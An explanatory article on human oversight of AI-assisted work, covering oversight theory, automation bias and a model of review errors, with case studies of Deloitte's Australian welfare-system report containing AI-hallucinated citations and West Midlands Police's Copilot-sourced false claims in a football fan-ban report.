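# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Work on Complex Problems

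## What human oversight of AI-assisted work means

Human oversight of AI-assisted work means checking an AI system's output, correcting its errors and taking responsibility for the result. It has become an everyday duty with the spread of general-purpose AI systems, which are built on large language models and which anyone can prompt in words to attempt almost any task. These systems can draft a government review, assemble the evidence for a police assessment, score an aid project or write much of the code in a large piece of software. AI agents can also plan many steps and carry them out with tools, while people give little direction in between. A person usually still signs the report or releases the software, which raises the question of how much of the work that person must understand if the AI did most of it.

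The question is hard because the work is complex. The work has many interacting parts, so a wrong assumption on page 10 of a costing can make a table on page 90 wrong. It has no single right answer, so two competent evaluators of the same irrigation scheme may write different reports that are both defensible. Several people each know part of it, and none of them could check the whole alone. Its errors surface late, sometimes after the money has been spent.

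*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's job has changed. Older AI systems typically gave one output, such as a risk score, and the overseer asked whether it was correct. Language models produce long texts and programs with no reference answer to check them against, and some of what they produce is hallucination, false content presented as fact. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

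Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. An organisation has to assign the task and train people for it. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not count as success.

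### In, on and over the loop

Most discussion of human oversight uses the phrase "human in the loop", which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises an action; and in machine learning, people label data and give feedback. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to resolve the resulting confusion by asking what the person's action causes.

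A human in the loop is a person who must act before a process can produce or release a result, such as a partner who must sign a consultancy report before it goes to the client. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human on the loop has a corrective role. They watch a process that runs without them and can stop or correct it, like an engineer monitoring an automatic software release.

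On a well-known scale of automation, one level has the computer act only if the human approves, and the next has it act unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Although these levels are adjacent, they lead to opposite results if the human falls asleep, because the computer does nothing at the first and acts at the second.

A human over the loop sets limits beforehand, such as which files an agent may change and how much it may spend, and does not watch each action. The closest category in Baum and Laux's scheme is "anticipatory involvement". Their example is a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, too fast for a driver to intervene, but lets a person adjust the distance at which braking starts. They add that the person must be able to revise the limits in light of what the system does; otherwise, setting them is ordinary design rather than oversight.

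The timing of a review also affects what the reviewer can change. Someone who reads the week's logs on Friday can change how the system behaves next week but cannot recall what went out on Monday. If outputs are released only after Friday's review, the reviewer can still stop a bad one.

### Why an approval step may supply no oversight

Organisations that worry about AI errors often add a mandatory sign-off. Baum and Laux call this a gate, and it guarantees only that somebody acted. If the approver clicks "yes" every time, the process produces the same outputs as it would without an approver, slightly later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

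Baum and Laux define oversight as a form of being on the loop, so a person who approves outputs is never an overseer in that role. This seems too strict. An editor who must approve every report and sends back the bad ones is surely exercising oversight. Gaube and colleagues, who include both Baum and Laux, give a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a single patient as an example of real-time oversight. The definition still suggests a good test for any sign-off, which is whether the person would have stopped a defective output.

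What oversight means in practice often depends on how much time the reviewer has. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention over many approvals in a row, makes careful checking even harder.

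The person who reviews AI-assisted work may also have an interest in the outcome. In many offices, the reviewer also commissioned the work and needs it finished by a deadline. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to fill both roles, but they warn of conflicts of interest and of judgement that the system has already shaped. They propose that a second person, further removed from the work, look for patterns across many outputs. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate three tasks: correcting single outputs, monitoring the system over weeks, and enforcing legal and contractual rules. This division suits complex work, where no one person knows enough to do all of it.

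An empty approval step can also do harm by making people trust an AI system more than they should. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Laux cited research in which people trusted an AI system more once they heard that a human was in the loop.

### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are all met to a degree that suits the context.

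- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and so is a right of objection in an office that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition, however diligent the person who holds it.
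- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, and no rival aim, such as a deadline or a sales target, crowds that out.

Epistemic access is the condition that bears most directly on how much the people in charge must understand. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to know enough to recognise trouble and act on it. For an aid evaluation, that might mean knowing what the interviews contained and which findings support the conclusion. For software, it might mean knowing which other systems a change can break. The overseer can be ignorant of much else, presumably including most of how a language model works. A team has cognitive debt when it understands less about its own system than it needs to in order to work on it.

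On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An organisation therefore cannot make someone morally responsible by putting their name on a form, whatever the legal position. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support from the overseers' perspective. Among people who oversaw a drone that crashed, those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt a weaker causal link to the crash, than those who had one. These are feelings, though, and people can be wrong to feel blameless.

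### The ironies of automation

Automation tends to erode the knowledge that oversight requires. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained this problem in industrial plants and flight decks. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate every task they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails.

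Both tasks are harder than they look. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have lost much of that skill. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called deskilling. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

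Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer is used because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge asked what standard they should use if human judgement had been inadequate in the first place. She concluded that the monitor had "an impossible task". Automatic control can also compensate for a fault, hiding it until nobody can bring it under control. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

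Only some of this applies to a reviewer at a desk. Bainbridge's operators often had seconds or minutes, and she thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Someone checking a report can take a week and open every source, if the organisation allows it. But unused skills still fade, and watching a mostly reliable system is still dull. Mitchell and colleagues argue that both problems already affect people who supervise AI agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging. The hidden fault also has a rough counterpart in AI-assisted work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent prose, or the presence of citations, as a sign that the content was accurate.

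### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it leaves out, despite available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a reviewer keeps a false figure because the draft contains it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

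*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group that had no alerts at all. The evidence that omissions are much harder to catch than commissions is weak, even though nothing on the page prompts a reviewer to question an omission. Omission errors were 13.5% more frequent overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three task conditions.

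Laziness does not fully explain why people fail to check automated systems. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to other things when a system nearly always works, and that people then become careless after a long run without bad consequences. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault that training or new procedures can fix, when several different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

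### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers also make errors of their own, by changing things that were right. Whether review helps therefore depends on more than how many errors it catches. Suppose an AI system produces N outputs and a share e of them is wrong. The catch rate c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, and the wrongful change rate f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The reviewer misses N·e·(1−c) of the original errors and adds N·(1−e)·f new ones, so the number left after review is

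N·e·(1−c) + N·(1−e)·f

Here are two invented examples, each with 1,000 outputs and a wrongful change rate of 1%.

| Error rate e | Catch rate c | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 7 | 9.9 | 16.9 |

Review removes about two-fifths of the errors in the first row and makes matters worse in the second. In general it reduces the number of errors only if

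e·c > (1−e)·f

that is, if the reviewer corrects more than they spoil. With an error rate of 5%, a catch rate above 19% is enough. With an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of the errors. The lower catch rate in the second row reflects the likely effect of a more reliable system on attention, but the result does not depend on it: a reviewer who still caught 60% would leave 13.9 errors where there had been 10. The wrongful change rate decides the matter. If the reviewer in the second row spoiled only one correct output in a thousand, about 8 errors would remain and review would help after all. A rule against changing anything without first finding evidence that it is wrong may thus do more good than an appeal to look harder.

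Measured catch rates are close to the invented ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and false statements at roughly the same rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge of teaching videos recognised 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. If they had acted on every alarm and every change to a correct output had made it wrong, their review would have reduced errors only where the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. This is a pessimistic bound, because reviewers may not change every output they flag.

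The formula weights all errors equally, however serious they are. In the second example, the reviewer corrects 3 errors and adds 9.9, so review would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were, on average, more than 3.3 times as serious as the added ones. This is quite possible when the reviewer removes an invented court case but makes a few good sentences worse.

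## The Deloitte review for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent books and attributed a false quotation to a judge. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, later released its correspondence with the firm under freedom of information law. So did the Department of Finance, which sets the rules for government contracts. These letters and emails show how the errors got from the drafting team to the public, and that part of what the press reported was wrong.

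### From the commission to the second correction

On 23 December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which relies on an IT system to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The system issued nearly 350,000 payment suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a statement by two Greens senators. For about A$440,000, Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the legislation and with policy. The final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it on 14 August. Deloitte found defects in the system and could not assure the government that the system followed the law.

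Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed outside her field. He said in The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". He told Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government over a report*, that he also knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether they had written the works attributed to them. He then alerted the media.

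On Friday 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of works that did not seem to exist. According to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department passed the list to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte replied that evening that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist wrote again, this time about an invented quotation in the body of the report.

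Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September to demand corrected documents, an account of how it had verified the citations, and repayment of the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, which she said was payment for a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the total. It sent a corrected report on 26 September, after what it called a comprehensive independent review under its Chief Risk Officer, and the department published this version on 3 October. The review evidently missed some mistakes, because the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections". Its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) does not list those corrections.

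### Two uses of AI

Deloitte used generative AI for two separate tasks, which press reports often treated as one. Jacobs wrote in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the tool for analysing the welfare system's code had produced the inaccurate references. In *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Paoli (2025) mentioned the disclosure of an AI system alongside the false citations without explaining that it concerned a different task. Deloitte had given a different account in a letter dated 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released.

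| | Code analysis | Finishing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Analysing the code of the welfare system | Completing and formatting citations; shortening a summary of a court case |
| Tool | ChatGPT-based tools on the department's own systems | MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, and ChatGPT |
| Client's consent | Yes, after a written proposal that covered the risks | No; Deloitte had not told the client |
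| Link to the citation errors | None that Deloitte reported | Likely contributed, by Deloitte's account |
| Among the changes Deloitte listed for the corrected report | Yes | No |

The last row is odd because when Deloitte listed its changes on 26 September, it included a new note on the AI tools that the client had approved but didn't mention the ones that had probably caused the trouble. Rudge complained to the press that Deloitte had failed to disclose its use of AI for "a core analytical task". The complaint was fair on behalf of the public, who had read a report with no such note, but the department had known about that use of AI all along.

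The department did not know how the citations had gone wrong. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause. Rishniw objected that her department had heard only of "poorly transcribed citations and references", and she asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing. Deloitte later conceded that it had not initially admitted to her department that it had used AI, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article. It had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

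Disclosing the use of a language model would have helped readers check the references. A reader who hears that a model completed a reference has reason to ask whether the cited work exists, while one who hears that a person copied it badly will look for typing errors.

### The errors and the checks that would have caught them

Deloitte said its team gave the AI tool a complete list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the required style. If the list was accurate, the easiest check was to compare every finished citation with it. That takes patience but no knowledge of law or welfare, and a short script could do most of it.

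The report cited one imaginary book by Crawford six times, with page references from 45 to 125. A search of a library catalogue or the publisher's website would have shown that the book did not exist. Rudge's expertise made him suspicious at a glance, but confirming the problem did not require it, and departmental staff did so when they went through the footnotes after the journalist's first enquiry. In a second set of records from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), they marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Some were out-of-date links or small slips. Others were stranger, such as a speech attributed to a "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", for whom staff found two people, a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

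The staff made mistakes too. Deloitte's statement of assurance and final report attributed the same essay by the welfare scholar Terry Carney to different law journals, but staff marked both citations "Accurate". They had presumably confirmed that the essay existed without checking the rest of the citation.

The report also misdescribed a court case. Deanna Amato had sued the government over robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for raising welfare debts. Deloitte misspelt the judge's name and quoted from paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have neither paragraph. It also gave a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. Anyone could have found these errors by opening the orders and looking up the number, but it would take a lawyer to judge whether the summary described the law correctly. Rudge thought misdescribing the case was more serious than citing the invented books,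 because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

The Amato passage would have been even easier to check. The team had already prepared a summary and asked an AI tool to shorten it. The shorter version should contain no quotation that is missing from the longer one, so a person comparing the two could have spotted anything the tool had added.

Another of Carney's works, a 2024 article, was cited with the correct journal, year, volume and issue but an invented title. Looking up the issue would have revealed the correct title in a minute. The harder problem is that Deloitte cited the article for a recommendation on how to develop and manage the IT system, while the journalist pointed out that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", roughly, welfare that depends on overly rigid conditions.

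Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic in nature" and argued that modular software would allow more individual treatment of claimants. Deloitte may well be right about software, but it presented this as its own argument, and an article criticising rigid conditions is at best weak evidence for it. To catch such a mismatch, a reviewer has to read the article and know enough about welfare policy and system design to compare the two claims.

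### Where a person could have stopped them

The people who used the AI tools had the earliest opportunity to catch the errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that every member of the team had been trained on the limits of generative AI and on reviewing all outputs against source materials. It is not publicly known why they did not follow that training. One plausible reason is that the work came at the end of a six-month project and looked like formatting, which people do not expect to change what a text says.

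Deloitte has given two accounts of its quality review. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed AI output and corrected some errors but not all. In a letter of apology dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025), chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account suggests that Deloitte should change how reviewers check AI output, because they missed too many errors, while the second suggests that it should enforce a suitable process that staff partly skipped. Both accounts may be true. The head of the department, Natalie James, told senators she believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, and the partner responsible was leaving the firm.

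The department also checked the draft. On 1 July an assistant director sent Deloitte twelve "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links in footnotes and three about page numbers. The department had until the end of the next day to send further comments. The official had evidently clicked on links, but the invented books and articles had none, so this check could not have caught them. Almost six weeks then passed between the date on the report and its publication, which was enough time for the line-by-line check that staff made after the journalist wrote.

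The department seems to have relied on Deloitte's quality control, which is understandable because clients hire consultants partly for expertise they lack. But this meant that accepting the report came close to the empty sign-off that Baum and Laux warn about. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer help explain the result. The department had the causal power, because it could refuse the report or withhold the last payment, but it had not looked closely enough to know that it should. Rudge knew about the errors but could only tell a journalist. He caught them partly because he worked at the same university as one of the supposed authors. A client cannot count on that kind of luck, especially if the report is never published and outsiders like Rudge cannot read it.

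### What bad citations reveal about the findings

Deloitte has maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department accepted this. Rudge replied that nobody can trust recommendations built on such a foundation. His best argument, reported in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, is that Deloitte replaced single false references with five or more real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not rested on any particular source.

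The replacements that Deloitte proposed on 22 August support him more in some places than in others. Deloitte kept Carney's article but gave its real title, so the writers probably had an actual source in mind. Deloitte replaced the book that the report cited six times with a chapter that Crawford had co-written, from the same publisher and year. The AI tool may have garbled a shortened note, but one chapter, cited without page numbers, now had to support six separate claims. Deloitte replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on social security with a real one by her on the Information Commissioner's office, introduced with "Cf", a lawyer's signal to compare. The original claim is unlikely to have come from that article. Deloitte and the department named different real books as the correct source for a second imaginary book by Crawford.

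Rudge called such citations "tokens of legitimacy" that the writers had used without reading. If he is right, Deloitte's defence that correcting the sources left the findings unchanged may be true because the findings had never depended on them.

The findings about the IT system presumably rested on the code, internal documents and interviews. Many footnotes refer to records "held on file", so outside readers can check only the published sources. The false citations, added while staff were finishing the text, are weak evidence about the earlier code analysis but better evidence about Deloitte's checking. The firm wrote that staff had also reviewed output from the code tools, yet its reviewers missed a good deal in the part that others could inspect. That is a reason to trust the unseen part less, but not to conclude that it is wrong. Even the Greens, who wanted a full refund, cited the substance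 of the report as confirmation that the penalty system's lawfulness was in doubt. The department has the code and can check it for a sample of the defects that Deloitte reported.

### Later reports and changes to contract rules

Similar errors soon surfaced in Canada, in a health report for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte just under $1.6 million. One of the report's citations credited a researcher, Tomblin Murphy, with a paper that "does not exist". She said she had worked with only three of the six other people named as its authors, Fortune (2025) reported. The province asked Deloitte to review the report, and the firm again stood by its conclusions, according to Semafor's *Deloitte faces new scrutiny over suspected AI-generated mistakes* (2025).

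Disclosing the use of AI is not enough to prevent errors, as a Deloitte report on merging universities in Western Australia shows. Deloitte stated in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, citing the Guardian's findings, relates that the report contained invented references and gave a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Simple addition could have caught the wrong total. Outside readers again found the errors, and the state ordered a corrected version, Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reported. The state has since suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months and demanded a full refund of the A$166,000 fee, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report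 Errors*. State officials also said that the errors had not altered the modelling or the findings.

Australia's federal contract rules have changed too, though the main change concerns ethics in general. Since 17 November 2025, officials have had to consider a supplier's ethical conduct when they award contracts, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing. Older clauses already required suppliers to report significant events that could harm the government's reputation. The department learned of Deloitte's errors from the press, and Deloitte told it that it did not think they would have the material adverse impact that such a clause covers. By December 2025 the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers and asking other departments about the firm's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian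 Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government's first three reports to the Senate on breaches of its supplier code contained none, but they cover only consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, so a breach in Deloitte's A$440,000 review would not appear.

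## The West Midlands Police report on football supporters

In October 2025 West Midlands Police wanted supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv banned from a game at Aston Villa on 6 November. The force sent local officials in Birmingham a report that gave the club's most recent match in the UK as a 2023 game against West Ham United, which never took place. Someone in the force later traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The officials had advised the ban eight days before they considered the report, although it became common to blame the ban on this hallucination.

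### How the ban came about

The officials sat on Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on safety at sports grounds. The fullest account of what the police told them is a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). It draws on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings.

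The police at first planned to let Maccabi's supporters attend. They changed their minds after reading Dutch reports on the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 and discussing it with Dutch commanders on a video call on 1 October. On 7 October the silver commander, who planned the operation, gave the advisory group an oral briefing, which Cooke found broadly accurate.

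Two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the supporters out, because the proposal had been challenged, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs. The gold commander, who was in overall charge, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained several inaccurate statements. Officers briefed the group orally again on 16 October and did not repeat those statements. The group then advised cutting Maccabi's ticket allocation to zero.

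The decision drew wide criticism, including from the prime minister, and the group met again on 24 October. Its chair asked the police to set out their information in writing for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The West Ham match appeared in that report, which the silver commander wrote. The ban stayed in place.

The invented match may therefore have helped to keep the ban in place, but it cannot have caused it. Some later accounts do not clearly separate the original decision from the decision to keep the ban. LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe* attributed the ban to safety concerns based on the inaccurate report. Even the police watchdog, the IOPC (Independent Office for Police Conduct), wrote in August 2026 that the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", which can be true only of the decision to keep the ban.

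### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 of the visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
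| Some 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police spoke of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single reported assault on one driver |
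| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, and pro-Palestinians had apparently thrown him in |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI, but the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. AI may therefore have contributed to the original ban, since some AI-sourced material was already in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the group advised the ban. The committee did not specify which claims came from AI. The letter stated, among other things, that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities.

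The false claims about Amsterdam matter more than the West Ham match, which on its own would be little evidence of how dangerous Maccabi's supporters were. The committee described the force's view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for the police recommendation. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend. AI may therefore have contributed to the original ban, though nobody has shown how much. The police's expectation of large protests also influenced the decision, and the committee could not rule out political pressure, since councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

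### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected both what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence for an existing belief and to accept it more readily than evidence against it. All seven errors about Amsterdam make the disorder look worse or put more of the blame on Maccabi's supporters, whereas carelessness alone would probably have produced errors in both directions. The police even reversed the roles in the incident at the canal, where the only known victim was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent was behind this.

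Reviewers are more likely to miss an AI error in these conditions because they tend to check what surprises them. An officer who already believes that the supporters attacked local people has little reason to question a claim that they threw someone into a river, but would go back to the Dutch reports after reading that they had behaved perfectly. Reviewers are therefore probably least likely to catch errors that fit their views, and these errors also strengthen those views.

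The wording of a query can add to the problem. Asking a language model what violence the supporters committed implies that they committed some, and the model may supply examples. The committee did not publish the query, so it is unknown whether this happened in Birmingham.

A reviewer with automation bias trusts a claim because a machine produced it, while one with confirmation bias would accept the same claim from a colleague. The figure of 5,000 officers seems to have come from a person. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called it a "professional assumption". The force had given the number as 2,000 in its letter of 10 October. A rule against AI would not have prevented this error, but anyone who compared the two documents would have seen the conflict.

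Asking the police for more justification seems to have made their evidence worse. Their spoken briefings to the group were mostly accurate, and the inaccuracies appeared in two documents they wrote after the chair asked them to explain a preference they already held. The committee thought the group had let them "further harden their evidence".

The force had intelligence that people in Birmingham were threatening to "arm themselves" against the visiting supporters, yet it told the group mostly about the danger from the supporters. The chair might have learned more by asking what evidence contradicted that account.

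The police also heard from few people who were likely to disagree. They spoke to Muslim and Christian representatives but consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. They asked the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters but apparently did not ask forces elsewhere that had dealt with them more recently.

### The checks that officers skipped

Some of the information in the report of 24 October should have gone through West Midlands Police's dedicated intelligence structure but never did. The intelligence bronze commander, the officer responsible for intelligence in the operation, took no part in preparing the report. Cooke found that, as a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. It also failed to remove sensitive intelligence before sending the report out, and someone then leaked the report to the media.

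Going through the intelligence structure might not have been enough to catch the invented match. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the IOPC is investigating a member of staff who had helped to research and compile the intelligence for the actual match. A validator who checked only whether the right unit had supplied a claim could have missed the error. Asking for the source of each claim would have been much more likely to expose it, because nobody could have produced a record of the invented match.

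The report did have senior approval. The silver commander appears to have repeated the letter's inaccurate statements with approval from the top of the force. This is close to the empty approval step that Baum and Laux describe, since the people who approved the report could have stopped it but evidently did not know its claims were wrong.

People outside the force missed the errors too. The committee criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police, given that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who holds the force to account, had asked Guildford, the chief constable, to explain inconsistencies in the evidence. On 1 December he told MPs that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that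 contradicted the police, but he seems to have given more weight to Guildford's assurance.

### The chief constable's evidence and its consequences

Guildford had to answer to Parliament for a claim whose origin he did not know. On 1 December 2025 he told the Home Affairs Committee that the claim about the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. By then people inside the force had disclosed the use of Copilot, but nobody had told him. He corrected his evidence in a letter of 12 January and apologised, explaining that he had honestly believed the advice he was given.

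The committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. It still found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him about AI in December and he then had five weeks to find out. He could have had someone ask the people who prepared the report where that sentence came from, which required no knowledge of how language models work.

After Cooke's letter appeared on 14 January, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*. Guildford retired that Friday. Foster, who had the power to dismiss him but did not use it, referred his conduct to the watchdog the following Monday, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Wood (2026) reported in *Police chief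 who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that Guildford left with almost £60,000.

On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating three people for possible gross misconduct. One is Guildford, who may have failed to ensure due diligence over the report. Another is a senior officer who led the work of compiling it. The third is the member of staff, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC is also investigating two more officers for possible misconduct. It has not decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

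Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work. It also describes the final inspection report, in which inspectors want chief constables to put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. They also want members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI and to have a person verify its output. HMICFRS's *West Midlands Police makes improvements in the service provided to the public* reports that, in a separate inspection, the inspectorate graded the force good in one area of policing and adequate in seven, so the failure does not seem to reflect a general collapse of the force.

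### Checking a fact and checking an analysis

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, argues that human verification, the usual remedy for AI errors, may be incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI. It compares language models with older, narrower systems, which produce a risk score or a facial match with a known error rate. An officer using a narrow system can add information the system lacks, such as the circumstances of the case, without redoing the calculation.

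A language model writes the analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. The AI's version is unnecessary if the reviewer already knows the right analysis, and it saves no work if the reviewer has to produce one. An organisation can therefore save time only to the extent that it gives up oversight.

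They add that an analysis can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because it may leave out evidence or give some of it too much weight. Fluent reasoning from a model also does not show that its conclusion is sound. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have worked out how to evaluate it for particular policing tasks.

The West Ham match is a counterexample if the argument is meant to cover every kind of error. A reviewer could have looked up Maccabi's past fixtures in a minute, without judging how dangerous the supporters were. Several of the claims about Amsterdam were almost as easy to check. The force had already read the official Dutch reports, so a reviewer could have checked them for the taxi drivers and the people in the river.

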